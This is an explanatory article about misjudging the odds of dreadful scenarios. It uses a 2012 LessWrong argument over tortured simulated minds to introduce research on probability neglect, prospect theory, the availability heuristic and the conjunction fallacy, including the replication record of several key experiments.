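# Failure of imagination in judging the odds of horrifying scenarios

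## The dispute over tortured simulated minds and the four questions inside it

People show a "failure of imagination" when they misjudge how likely an event is because some possibility never occurred to them. The phrase appears in inquiries into surprise attacks, in philosophy and in arguments about the far future. Critics use it against people who fix on one terrible scenario and forget what else might happen, but also, conversely, against people who call a scenario very unlikely only because they cannot think how it would come about. Both criticisms appeared within a few comments of each other in an online argument about the torture of simulated minds, or "sims", which are minds that run as computer programs. Such a program could suffer only if it were conscious, and whether it would be is an open question.

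### The exchange of June 2012

LessWrong is a discussion site about reasoning and artificial intelligence, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote many of the posts it grew from. In 2012 its members were rereading those posts in order. On 14 June, MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Design Space of Minds in General*, opened the comments on one of them, Yudkowsky's *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), which warns against sweeping claims about what all possible minds do. "Mind design space" is the set of all possible minds, usually pictured as a set of programs. Human minds closely resemble each other and occupy a tiny part of it.

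The first commenter, stcredzero, pointed out that a few tens of thousands of researchers could build only a small fraction of the possible AIs in the near future. Then a member called Shmi quoted Yudkowsky's warning, said it came to mind whenever someone brought up tortured sims, and asked, "What are the odds of it happening?"

DanielLC put the odds "somewhere in the vicinity of 100%" and hoped that euphoric sims would be more common. A third commenter, whose account no longer exists, asked whether Shmi had a formal specification of a tortured mind. Shmi did not see the purpose of the request and repeated that what people mean by torture is "apriori a tiny speck" among all possible Turing machines, so nobody should worry about sim torture until somebody can compute at least a rough estimate with error bars. Shmi attributed the worry to "a standard cognitive bias", a failure of imagination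 in which the mention of 3^^^3 sims being tortured and killed is horrifying enough to block any analysis of the odds. Shmi compared people who worry about this to those who picture aliens as human-looking and sexually compatible with humans.

The commenter with the deleted account made two objections. Shmi could not skip the definition, because a probability has to be the probability of some proposition, and Shmi had given no reason for thinking the class of tortured minds tiny. The commenter granted that nobody had more than rules of thumb to support any value of the probability, but found it ironic that Shmi spoke of a failure of imagination, since people who call a class very small a priori are often accused of the same failure. In a last reply, Shmi asked why anyone should single out this possibility from unimaginably many others without an estimate of how common it is.

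MinibearRex took the enormous number as an allusion to the site's ethical thought experiments, which nobody expects to come true, but Shmi thought this was a misunderstanding. In another reply, wedrifid objected that someone would create such minds, on purpose or by mistake, rather than draw them at random from the space of possible minds.

Readers voted Shmi's opening comment down to −3 and DanielLC's answer up to +3, but a handful of votes is evidence of the site's mood and hardly of the odds. The deleted account was plainly right on the definition, and a side conversation in MinibearRex's thread shows why. stcredzero suggested there that our own world, with its joy mixed into boredom, pain and decay, might count as a torture sim, and suspected that most conceivable worlds are slightly worse than neutral. Tortured minds may be the majority if "torture" covers such worlds, but very rare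 if it means deliberate agony without relief. Shmi and DanielLC could have meant different things by the word from the start.

### Turing machines, priors and 3^^^3

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an endless tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules for what to write and which way to move next. For every program an ordinary computer can run, there is a Turing machine that does the same computation, so "all possible Turing machines" amounts to "all possible programs". Shmi therefore assumes that a mind is a kind of program. Yampolskiy (2014) makes the same assumption openly in *The Universe of Minds*, which equates all minds with software and then proves that there are infinitely many of them. Calling part of an infinite set "a tiny speck" has no meaning without a measure, which is a rule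 that assigns sizes to parts of the set, and Shmi didn't supply one. Shmi also switched from minds in the first comment to Turing machines in the second, and most Turing machines are not minds.

"A priori" means before looking at evidence about the case. An a priori probability, or prior, is a starting estimate that is then updated with evidence. So tortured minds could be rare a priori but still turn out to be common, given evidence about who builds minds and why.

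A reference class is the group of cases that a particular case is counted among. An insurer estimating how long a 70-year-old smoker will live can look at 70-year-olds, smokers, or people who are both, and will get different answers. The choice is much wider for tortured sims, which can be counted among all programs, all minds, or the minds that some civilisation will actually run.

The number 3^^^3 is written in up-arrow notation, which the computer scientist Donald Knuth introduced for very large integers. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, and each further arrow repeats the operation before it:

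- 3^3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27
- 3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987
- 3^^^3 = 3^^(3^^3), a tower of exponents made of 7,625,597,484,987 threes

A tower of three threes equals about 7.6 trillion. A tower of four equals a number about 3.6 trillion digits long, which is far larger than the number of atoms in the known universe, about 10^80. The full tower has more than seven trillion further layers.

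The number 3^^^3 was in regular use on the site by 2012. In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to run a Turing machine that simulates and kills 3^^^^3 people, a number with one more arrow. The threat takes only a few words to state, so its probability may shrink much more slowly than the number of victims grows. Another of Yudkowsky's thought experiments compares 3^^^3 people each getting a dust speck in the eye with a single person being tortured. Shmi's "tortured and killed 3^^^3 sims" seems to combine the two.

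Counting victims also becomes difficult with a number this large. The post *3^^^3 holes and <10^(3*10^31) pigeons (or vice versa)* considers a being made of 10^30 parts, each of which can be in 10^30 states. Such a being has at most (10^30)^(10^30) = 10^(3×10^31) different states, and a tower of only five threes exceeds that. So if 3^^^3 such beings existed, nearly all of them would be exact duplicates of others at any given moment. The scenario leaves open whether a thousand identical copies in pain count as a thousand victims or one.

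### Two opposite errors under one name

Shmi accused people who worry about tortured sims of a failure of imagination, in which someone fixes on a vivid possibility and overlooks the alternatives. For example, a nervous passenger who hears a thump after take-off thinks of a failing engine, but not of the wheels folding into the fuselage or a trolley hitting a wall. Engine failure therefore seems far likelier to the passenger than it is.

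Anxious people rate the events they fear as more likely than other people do. *Evaluating Perceived Probability of Threat-Relevant Outcomes and Temporal Orientation in Flying Phobia* cites a study by Öst and Csatlos in which people with claustrophobia gave higher probabilities than a control group to the kinds of bad events claustrophobics fear. The two groups did not differ in their estimates for other bad events or for good ones. But this comparison does not show whether fear raised the estimates or high estimates produced the fear, and it does not show that the people with claustrophobia had overlooked anything.

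The opposite error is to treat an event as rare because one cannot think of ways it could happen. A homeowner far from any river skips flood insurance without thinking of a burst pipe, a blocked street drain or a torn washing-machine hose. Overlooking these causes makes the homeowner's estimate of the risk too low. The commenter whose account was deleted had this error in mind.

The best-known official use of the phrase "failure of imagination" is in the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report on the attacks of 2001. Its chapter *Foresight-and Hindsight* listed imagination first among four kinds of government failure. Yet a suicide hijacking was, in the Commission's words, "imaginable, and imagined". In August 1999 the intelligence office of the Federal Aviation Administration included it among a few main scenarios for a hijacking by Bin Ladin's organisation. Its analysts judged it unlikely because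 they assumed that hijackers want to bargain, and they saw no motive for a hijacking that would leave no opening for talks to free imprisoned extremists.

The 9/11 Commission itself warned that hindsight makes this look easier than it was. Richard Clarke, who chaired the government's Counterterrorism Security Group, testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one speculative theory among many, amid at least tens of thousands of threat reports. An analyst who believed every report would have made the passenger's mistake repeatedly. *The 911 Commission Report Limitations of Imagination*, congressional testimony published by Brookings, argued that more imagination would help, but that good intelligence work also needs good judgment.

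Philosophers make a version of the homeowner's error. In an essay on artificial intelligence for the journal *Daedalus*, Daniel Dennett argued that thinkers exploring a large range of ideas avoid some of them as much because they seem silly as because they seem contradictory. Hobbes and Leibniz would never have wondered what a million tiny gears spinning millions of times a second could do, because they had no way to take the idea seriously, even though it involved no contradiction.

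Both errors come from an incomplete list of possibilities. Leaving out rival outcomes makes a person overestimate the event, while leaving out routes to it makes them underestimate it. Most people leave out some of each, so "you lack imagination" is a weak argument on its own. It does not settle whether a worried person's estimate should go down or up unless the accuser names some of the missing entries. Shmi pointed to the vast number of other possible programs without showing that they would exist instead of tortured sims. Many different programs can exist side by side, whereas a thump on an aeroplane usually has one cause. DanielLC named no route to tortured sims.

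### Four questions inside "what are the odds?"

Part of the quarrel disappears once Shmi's question comes apart. "What are the odds of it happening?" can ask for any of these:

1. What share of all possible minds are tortured minds?
2. What share of the minds that actually exist, now or later, are tortured minds?
3. How likely is it that at least one tortured sim ever exists?
4. How likely is it that sims suffer on a vast scale?

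Shmi's "tiny speck" refers to the share of possible minds that are tortured. DanielLC's "100%" makes most sense as the probability that at least one tortured sim will ever exist. On that reading, the hope for more euphoric sims is about the shares of each among minds that actually exist. The horror at 3^^^3 victims concerns scale. Tortured minds could be a tiny fraction of possible minds even if at least one is almost certain to exist.

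The share of possible things that have a property can differ greatly from the share of actual things that have it. For example, almost every possible string of a hundred letters is gibberish, but almost none of the hundred-letter strings in a library's books are.

The gap between a share and the chance of at least one case is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that a civilisation runs N sims and that each has the same small chance p of being tortured, independently of the rest. The expected number of tortured sims is N × p, and the chance that there is at least one is

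1 − (1 − p)^N, which for small p is very nearly 1 − e^(−Np).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that N is a trillion and p is one in a billion. The expected number of tortured sims is then 1,000, and the chance that there are none is about e^(−1000). At least one case is therefore virtually certain, even though the expected share is only one in a billion. With the same p and a million sims, the chance of at least one case falls to about one in a thousand. It reaches one half at roughly 690 million sims. Anyone who gives DanielLC's answer is therefore assuming something about how many sims there will be, or about the risk to each one, and should state that assumption.

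A thousand tortured sims would be a horror, but nowhere near the scale that Shmi mentioned. Writers on the far future use the term "s-risk" for a risk of suffering far greater than all suffering on Earth so far. In the example, the number of tortured sims would almost always be between 900 and 1,100, and the chance of a million or more is practically zero. These figures assume that each sim's fate is independent of the others', which is doubtful because people copy programs. If many sims run the same code under the same operator, they may well all be tortured or all be spared. The table keeps a trillion sims and a chance of one in a billion for each, and changes only how their fates are correlated.

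| How the fates of the sims hang together | Expected number tortured | Chance of at least one | Chance of a million or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sim independent of the others | 1,000 | almost 1 | almost 0 |
| 1,000 independent batches of a billion, one fate per batch | 1,000 | about 1 in a million | about 1 in a million |
| One fate for all the sims | 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

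The expected number of tortured sims is the same in every row. From the top row to the bottom, the chance that any sims are tortured falls by a factor of a billion, while the chance of a catastrophe rises from practically zero to a probability large enough to state. Someone who knows only that the expected share of sims being tortured is one in a billion cannot tell which row describes the world, and so cannot answer the questions about existence and scale.

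Doubt about whether programs can be conscious also applies to all the sims at once. If there is an even chance that no program can feel anything, the chance that at least one sim ever suffers is at most one half, however many trillions of them run. DanielLC's figure depends on near-certainty that programs can suffer, as well as on a large number of sims.

### A forum label, and the effects behind it

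Shmi called failure of imagination a standard cognitive bias, but "failure-of-imagination bias" is a label from a forum, and psychology has no established effect of that name with a definition and a body of experiments behind it. Shmi described at least two separate problems. People may think of only one possibility out of many, or strong feeling may stop them from weighing the odds. Either can happen without the other. A bored clerk may overlook alternatives, and a terrified patient may know the full list of diagnoses and still not care how probable each one is.

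Psychologists have studied several effects that the label could describe. People may react to how bad an outcome is while hardly responding to its probability. They may take the ease of picturing an event as a sign that it is likely, or give too little probability to causes that nobody has listed for them. Each of these claims has been tested in its own experiments and could be wrong even if the others are right. For example, evidence that dread makes people insensitive to probability would support Shmi's remark about horror but have no bearing on the "tiny speck".

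## How dread pushes probability out of a decision

Shmi's remark about horror fits best with probability neglect, in which people react to how bad an outcome is and hardly at all to how likely it is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this pattern in *Probability Neglect* (2002). He explains that someone who pays $100 to eliminate a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $900 may simply dislike risk. If the same person would also pay $100 to eliminate a 1-in-100,000 chance of the same loss, he sees a serious problem, because the danger is a hundred times smaller.

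Neglecting a probability is different from overestimating it. A traveller may know that plane crashes are extremely rare and still take the train. Picturing a crash can also make it seem more likely, and Sunstein admits that the two effects are often hard to tell apart in practice. Taking the train need not be a mistake, because some people avoid flying when they expect to be frightened for the whole flight, which is far more certain than a crash.

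### Feelings that follow the outcome

According to the usual explanation, a person who hears about a dreadful outcome, such as a painful electric shock, pictures it and feels dread at once. Loewenstein, Weber, Hsee and colleagues (2001), in *Risk as Feelings*, call such immediate reactions "anticipatory emotions". The person pictures the same shock whether its chance is 1% or 99%, so the dread is about the same. If the person then decides by how the prospect feels, the stated chance has little effect on the decision.

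Physiological evidence supports the middle step. Sunstein describes experiments in which people waited through a countdown for a shock of stated strength and probability. Their physical reactions increased with the strength of the shock but not with its probability. The last step is less secure. In another experiment he cites, people named the highest price they would pay for various risky investments. Their prices changed with the probabilities of gain and loss, but their reported worry barely did. So a person can feel the same dread at very different odds and still take the odds into account, at least when the stakes are money.

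Sunstein accepts that large differences in probability often change what people do. He argues only that they matter much less than standard theory predicts when strong feelings are involved.

### Distorted probabilities and ignored ones

Psychologists disagree about what happens to the probability in that last step. On one account people still use it, but in a distorted form. The best-known version is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. It describes people as if they multiplied the value of each outcome by a decision weight, which depends on the outcome's probability. One common formula for the weight is

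w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

Here p is the stated probability, γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, measures how sensitive a person is to differences in probability, and δ (delta) raises or lowers the whole curve. If γ and δ both equal 1, w(p) = p and there is no distortion. A smaller γ makes the curve steep near 0% and 100% and flat in between, so a person gives small probabilities too much weight and barely distinguishes those in the middle.

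People regularly give rare events too much weight in decisions about money. Online participants did so in both experiments in *Generated outcomes in risky choice reveal biased sampling and sequential dependencies*, a recent study of gambles. Researchers disagree about what strong feeling adds to this effect.

Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, estimated γ and δ from the choices of 82 students in Basel. Each student chose 44 times between two drugs that might cause unpleasant side effects, and 44 times between two possible losses of money. Among the students who saw the side effects without a price attached, γ averaged 0.49 for money and 0.34 for side effects, while δ averaged 1.72 for money and 5.58 for side effects. With these averages, a 1% chance of a side effect gets a weight of about 54%. Since 0.01^0.34 is about 0.209 and 0.99^0.34 is about 0.997,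 the weight is (5.58 × 0.209) / (5.58 × 0.209 + 0.997).

| Stated probability | Weight without distortion | Weight for a money loss | Weight for a side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 15% | 54% |
| 99% | 99% | 94% | 96% |

Without distortion, the larger risk counts 99 times as much as the smaller one. It counts about six times as much with the average values for money, and less than twice as much with the average values for side effects. Individual students varied widely, especially in δ, so the table does not describe any particular person.

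On the rival account, people with strong feelings ignore probability altogether. They might follow the minimax rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is mildest. *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, 2014) gives the example of a patient who would pay 20 Swiss francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. One drug causes fever with a probability of 15%, the other insomnia with a probability of 10%. The average loss is 0.15 × 20 = 3 francs for the fever drug and 0.10 × 25 = 2.50 francs for the insomnia drug, so a patient who weighs outcomes by probability should take the insomnia drug. A patient who follows minimax takes the fever drug because fever is the milder outcome, and would still take it if the chances were 90% for fever and 1% for insomnia.

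The difference matters to anyone trying to calm a frightened person with statistics. People who distort probabilities will respond a little to the news that a danger is a thousand times rarer than it seemed, while those who ignore them will respond only to hearing that it is impossible. The two accounts are hard to tell apart in data because, as γ falls towards zero, the weight becomes the same for every probability between 0% and 100%, and the choice depends on the outcomes alone.

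### Kisses, fines and electric shocks

In prospect theory as Kahneman and Tversky stated it, the weight a person gives an outcome depends only on its probability. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, proposed that feeling bends the curve relating probability to weight, and bends it more for affect-rich outcomes, those that stir strong emotion. If they are right, a small chance of something exciting or dreadful should carry more weight than the same chance of something dull with the same cash value.

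The first test of the idea used something pleasant. Forty people, in two groups of 20, chose between a kiss from their favourite film star and $50. In the group certain to receive the prize they chose, 7 people (35%) preferred the kiss. In the group with only a 1% chance of receiving it, 14 (70%) did.

This result did not replicate when *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), a project that retested well-known findings across many laboratories, repeated the experiment with 7,218 people. In the replication, 51% of people preferred the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely, a small difference in the opposite direction to the original. The standardised effect size, d, for which 0.2 is conventionally considered small, was −0.08 (95% confidence interval −0.13 to −0.03), compared with 0.74 in the original experiment. With only 40 people, the original could easily have produced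 a large effect by chance, so the replication is much better evidence.

Rottenstreich and Hsee's better-known experiment was about dread. Participants imagined facing some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, or of a $20 fine, and said how much they would pay to avoid it. Each person saw only one probability. The median payment to avoid the fine rose from $1 at a 1% chance to $18 at 99%, while the median payment to avoid the shock rose only from $7 to $10.

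People offered more to avoid the shock than the fine when the chance of either was 1%, but less when it was 99%. Rottenstreich and Hsee thought that when an outcome stirs strong emotion, people still distinguish certainty from uncertainty but give little weight to differences among the probabilities in between.

Klein and colleagues did not retest the shock experiment, and FORRT's replication database lists only their failed attempt for *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. That failure weakens the general theory, which was supposed to cover hope as well as fear, but it doesn't show whether the shock result would hold up. Participants in the shock experiment also never received a shock, and people may be poor judges of what they would pay to avoid one.

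In *A shocking experiment*, Berns, Capra and colleagues (2007) gave 37 volunteers real electric shocks. They first raised the voltage until each person could bear no more, then kept every shock below that limit. Each volunteer lay in a brain scanner with electrodes on the left foot and made 60 choices between a stronger shock with a lower probability and a weaker shock with a higher one, learning the outcome seconds after each choice. The researchers used these choices to estimate a weighting curve with another formula from Tversky and Kahneman, p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ). The median γ was 0.685, close to the 0.69 that Tversky and Kahneman had found for imaginary losses of money.

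With that value, a 1-in-6 chance of a shock counts as about 23% and a 5-in-6 chance as about 70%. These volunteers distorted probabilities as people do with money, but they didn't ignore them. Still, the experiment contradicts Rottenstreich and Hsee less than it seems to, because its lowest probability was 1 in 6 and it didn't test how people treat a 1% chance of pain. Berns and colleagues also had no comparison group that chose between losses of money. *Money does not stink* (von Helversen, Coppin and Scheibehenne, 2020) suggests that such a group, given the same gambles, might have been even more sensitive to probability. It adds that the difference may fade when people experience the outcome repeatedly.

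### A gruesome description and a tenfold risk

Sunstein cites a study in which people offered about the same insurance premium whether the risk was 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. This result alone doesn't show that dread made them ignore the probability, because few people have an intuitive sense of such small numbers, especially when they see only one of them. To isolate the effect of emotion, a researcher has to keep the outcome and the probabilities the same and change only how upsetting the outcome sounds.

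Sunstein tried this with 83 law students at the University of Chicago. He asked how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water, using figures close to those the US Environmental Protection Agency had to consider. Some students read about a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 and others 1 in 100,000. Half the groups read only that the risk was of cancer, while the others also read that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful and ate away at the internal organs. The students ticked one of seven amounts from $0 to "$800 or more".

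*Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) gives more results from the same experiment, conducted at Harvard Law School in 2008. The table shows mean payments, with medians in brackets.

| School and risk | Plain description | Gruesome description |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 1 in 1,000,000 | $71 ($25) | $133 ($100) |
| Chicago, 1 in 100,000 | $194 ($100) | $241 ($100) |
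| Harvard, 1 in 1,000,000 | $59 ($25) | $211 ($200) |
| Harvard, 1 in 100,000 | $241 ($100) | $250 ($100) |

The gruesome wording raised payments mostly for the smaller risk. At Harvard, it more than tripled the mean payment to eliminate a 1-in-a-million risk, but added only about 4% for a risk ten times larger. At Chicago, it added 87% for the smaller risk and 24% for the larger. As a result, the mean payment at Harvard was four times as high for the larger risk when the description was plain, but less than a fifth higher when it was gruesome.

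Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, point out that prospect theory alone does not predict this. Its weighting curve predicts that people will pay much less than ten times as much to remove a risk ten times as large, but not that the ratio between the two payments will depend on the adjectives used to describe the risk.

This evidence is weak, however. The Chicago difference between plain and gruesome wording was not statistically significant, and it appears only when the increases are measured in percentages. In dollars, the larger risk raised the mean payment by similar amounts, $123 with the plain description and $108 with the gruesome one. The Harvard pattern is more striking but comes from very small groups. Nineteen students answered the plain version of the 1-in-a-million question and fifteen answered the gruesome version, so two or three people ticking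 "$800 or more" could change a mean substantially. The medians are coarse because the answer sheet offered nothing between $100 and $200. The 2010 chapter also gives the Chicago median for the gruesome 1-in-a-million risk as $200, while Sunstein's original table gives it as $100.

Both articles also draw on experiments by Peter Sandman and colleagues that compared nuclear waste, which makes people angry at whoever put it there, with radon, a natural gas that seeps into basements and angers hardly anyone. People responded the same way to nuclear-waste risks of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. Sandman's team estimated that outrage affected people's reactions about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Comparisons with everyday risks reduced this effect, but only to the equivalent of about a 2,000-fold difference. Anger, like fear, may therefore make people less sensitive to probability.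 But the two risks also differ in other ways, such as who is to blame and who ought to pay.

Sunstein and Zeckhauser later ran a shock experiment, asking how much money people would want to accept a chance of a painful but harmless shock. People asked for the same amount whether the chance was 1% or 100%. This is the purest case of neglect in the literature, and it goes further than Rottenstreich and Hsee's result, since even certainty made no difference. But as von Helversen and colleagues note, the experiment had no control group. Without people pricing some dull outcome at the same odds, nobody can tell how much of the insensitivity to probability came from dread.

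### Side effects, hotel rooms and bad smells

A fairer comparison matches the dreaded outcome and the dull one in value for each person. Pachur and colleagues first asked students what they would pay to avoid each of 12 side effects, from fatigue to memory loss. The students then chose between drugs with those side effects and, in a separate task, between losses of the sums they had named. If the feelings made no difference, their choices in the two tasks should have agreed. In the first study, 40 students reversed their preference between matching problems 46% of the time.

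The researchers then tested which of two rules better fitted each student's choices. One was expected value, which multiplies each loss by its probability, and the other was minimax. A second study, about hotel amenities such as a sea view, replaced minimax with maximax, which compares only the best outcomes. Suter and colleagues later replaced expected value with prospect theory, which gave the view that people use probabilities a better chance of explaining the choices. Each pair of figures in the table gives the share of people for money and then for the affect-rich outcomes. The last row covers the students who saw no prices beside the side effects.

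| Experiment | Best fitted by a rule that uses probability | Best fitted by a rule that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Pachur and colleagues, side effects, 40 people | 60% → 30% | 5% → 45% |
| Pachur and colleagues, hotel amenities, 80 people | 94% → 59% | 4% → 39% |
| Pachur and colleagues, side effects, 96 people | 73% → 20% | 21% → 76% |
| Suter and colleagues, side effects, 42 people | 95% → 29% | 0% → 31% |

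The shift away from probability appears every time, but its size depends heavily on which model is used for comparison. A rule that ignores probability describes the choices of as many as three quarters of the students better than plain expected value does. It does better than prospect theory for fewer than a third, and 40% of the students fit neither of those two models well enough to classify. When Pachur and colleagues pooled the choices in each study and compared rules that ignore probability with prospect theory, neither approach clearly fit the affect-rich problems better. Some people probably ignore the odds when the outcomes are nasty, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that most do.

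In their third study, Pachur and colleagues also recorded what people looked at. Students had to click on boxes on a screen to see the outcomes and probabilities. When the choice involved money, they clicked about equally often on outcomes (5.6 times per problem) and probabilities (5.5). When it involved side effects, they clicked less often on both, but the drop was steeper for probabilities (to 4.0) than for outcomes (to 4.5), as the theory predicts. They still opened probability boxes four times per problem before choosing a drug, so many of them read the probabilities even if they then gave them little weight.

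One objection to all these comparisons is that people may find it awkward to multiply "fever" by 15%, because fever, unlike money, doesn't come as a number. Suter and colleagues therefore showed half of their students each side effect with the price that the student had put on it. The gap between the two kinds of choice stayed much the same. γ was also lower for more upsetting sums of money than for less upsetting ones (0.23 against 0.42), and for worse side effects than for milder ones (0.22 against 0.29). These results make the format a less likely explanation, although larger losses differ from smaller ones in more than the feelings they provoke.

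Because the Basel students never took any of the drugs, von Helversen and colleagues also ran a study with a dreaded outcome they could deliver, unpleasant smells. Sixty students in Geneva sniffed eight odours, including faeces, old socks and sweat, and said how much they would pay to avoid smelling each one again for a minute. The researchers then offered them gambles between odours and matching gambles between losses of money. At the end, they drew one decision at random and carried it out. They excluded 12 students who had put a price on too few odours to make the gambles possible.

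In every choice, one option carried the worse outcome with a lower probability. The remaining 48 students chose that option 72% of the time for money but 56% for smells. With smells, they more often accepted a higher chance of a mild smell to avoid a lower chance of a foul one. They also took the better bet, judged by the prices they had named, less often for smells (69%) than for money (77%). The weighting curve was flatter for smells, and the data favoured a difference in γ by 27 to 1. Random guessing would have pulled the choices for smells towards 50% from both sides, but in all but one of the gambles, students took the low-probability option less often for smells than for money.

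This is the best evidence that real, unpleasant outcomes reduce people's sensitivity to probability, but it comes from one experiment on a few dozen students, most of them women. Other experiments with real outcomes have had mixed results. One found that people who could smell freshly baked cookies ignored the odds of winning them, but a later team failed to reproduce the result. Another found the largest distortion for supermarket vouchers, which arouse little emotion.

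### When nobody states a probability

In almost all of these experiments, researchers state a probability and then watch what people pay or choose, which tests how people use a probability they already have. Nobody can state a probability for tortured sims, and Shmi's complaint was about an earlier stage, when horror supposedly keeps people from working out the odds. A person could estimate the odds carefully and then ignore the answer, or never attempt an estimate but respond sensibly if somebody supplied one. The experiments give fair support to the idea that dread weakens the influence of a known probability, but only indirect evidence that it "blocks" estimation.

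Another possible explanation for why people who worry about sims never ask about the odds is that people often don't ask how likely something is. Sunstein cites research in which people making imaginary business decisions rarely asked for data on probabilities, and other research in which people deciding whether to buy a product warranty did not bring up the chance of a breakdown. Neither decision involves anything horrifying, so a failure to ask about the odds is not in itself a sign that horror caused it.

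Sunstein allows that when nobody can assign probabilities, people might do well to concentrate on the worst case. This exception applies to someone thinking about tortured sims, who has no probability to ignore, unlike the student who discards information by ignoring a stated 10% chance of insomnia. But a rule of avoiding the worst case gives little guidance when every course of action could conceivably lead to catastrophe, and the exception doesn't apply if even a rough estimate is possible.

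We also can't conclude that people worry too much just because they neglect probability. If their dread is about the same at every probability, it will be excessive when the danger is remote and may be too weak when the danger is nearly certain. In Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiment, people offered $18 to avoid a 99% chance of a fine but only $10 to avoid a 99% chance of a shock. To test Shmi's claim directly, researchers could choose a horrifying event and a dull one that are equally common, and ask people to estimate the probability of each without being told it. If horror blocks estimation, fewer people should manage an estimate for the horrifying event, or their estimates should be worse.

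## How picturing an event changes its apparent likelihood

When people aren't given a probability, they often estimate it by how easily they can think of examples. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, named this rule of thumb the availability heuristic. Someone wondering how common divorce is in their town may think of divorced acquaintances and conclude that divorce is common if several come to mind quickly. People use imagined events in the same way. If they can easily think of ways for a politician to lose an election, they tend to expect a defeat.

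The heuristic often gives reasonable answers, because frequent events are usually easier to recall and likely events are usually easier to imagine. It misleads people when something other than frequency makes an event easy to picture. A driver who has just passed an overturned car may feel for a while that accidents are more likely, although the road is no more dangerous than before.

### From counting words to inventing scenarios

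Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of the letters K, L, N, R and V appears more often in first or third place in English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters, and the median guess was that each letter was twice as common in first place as in third. Words that start with K are easier to think of than words with K in third place. FORRT's *Availability*, a page in the database that also lists the failed kiss experiment, records one replication, in which about 2,900 people made the same mistake (d = 0.50).

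Psychologists are less sure whether people doing such a task judge by how many K words they find or by how easy the search feels. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) reviewed the experiments on felt ease, and give the example of a husband who becomes surer of how much he loves his wife because a memory came to him quickly, regardless of what he remembered. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that these experiments provide no real support for the idea that felt ease affects judgment. Journals prefer successful experiments, and by its calculation this bias alone could explain 200 significant results in the literature. The only registered replication, by Groncki and colleagues, didn't support the effect either. So people do seem to overestimate things they can readily think of, but the feeling of ease may not be the reason.

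When an event has never happened, there are no past cases to count. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people then make up a scenario leading from the present to the event. If they can't think of a reasonable one, they consider the event impossible or very unlikely. If they think of many, or of a single gripping one, they consider it probable. Failures of imagination would therefore make people underestimate some events and overestimate others. Tversky and Kahneman also thought that a compelling scenario makes it harder to come up with others, especially ones with a different ending. A passenger who hears a thump and thinks of engine failure might therefore never consider that the wheels made the noise. But all ten of their experiments used questions with countable answers, so these ideas about scenarios were conjecture.

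Their example of underestimation was Robert Kates's 1962 finding that people managing flood plains seemed to treat recent floods as the upper limit of what they should worry about. Kates blamed much of this on their inability to imagine floods unlike any that had occurred. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, suspects that people underestimate the risk of human extinction for the same reason, since humanity has never experienced its own extinction.

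### Why a detailed story can seem likelier than a vague one

Details often make a scenario easier to picture, but they can't make it more probable. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A),

because A happens in every case where both happen. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when someone judges the combination to be likelier than one of its parts.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983) demonstrated the fallacy in *Extensional versus intuitive reasoning* with 245 students at the University of British Columbia. In April 1982, half of the students estimated how likely it was that a huge flood would drown more than 1,000 people in North America the following year. The other half estimated how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause a flood with the same death toll that year. A flood caused by a Californian earthquake would almost certainly be in North America, so the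 second event can't be more likely than the first. Yet the average estimate was 3.1% for the flood caused by an earthquake and 2.2% for a flood from any cause. These averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of very high answers.

Professional forecasters made the same error. Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them working analysts. One group put the chance of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983 at 0.14%. The other group put the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension at 0.47%, more than three times as high.

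In both cases each participant saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, and the comparison doesn't show which group was further from the truth. Students who read about a flood in general may have thought of rivers and hurricanes but forgotten earthquakes. Their 2.2% would then have been too low, and the detailed story would have helped the other students by reminding them of a cause. The flood result could therefore reflect either an underestimate by students who failed to imagine a cause or an overestimate by those who read the detailed story.

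Tversky and Kahneman think that stories containing a cause are especially misleading because people start their estimates from the wrong number. Suppose the chance of a large earthquake is 10% and the chance that such an earthquake causes a deadly flood is 20%. The chance of both is 0.10 × 0.20 = 2%. But people more naturally ask how likely a flood would be after an earthquake. Someone who starts from that 20% and adjusts downwards may stop well above 2%.

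A small change to the question can prevent many of these errors. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a health survey of adult men, 65% gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men of any age who had had one. Only 31% made this mistake when they first estimated how many of the men were over 55, and 25% did when the question asked for numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages. With both changes, 11% did.

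Details can also make a reassuring story too convincing. Yudkowsky describes an argument that nobody needs to worry about some danger because of A, B, C, D and E, where the failure of any one of them could end in human extinction. If each has an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is 0.9^5, or about 59%. A listener who finds each step believable may be much more than 59% confident in the argument.

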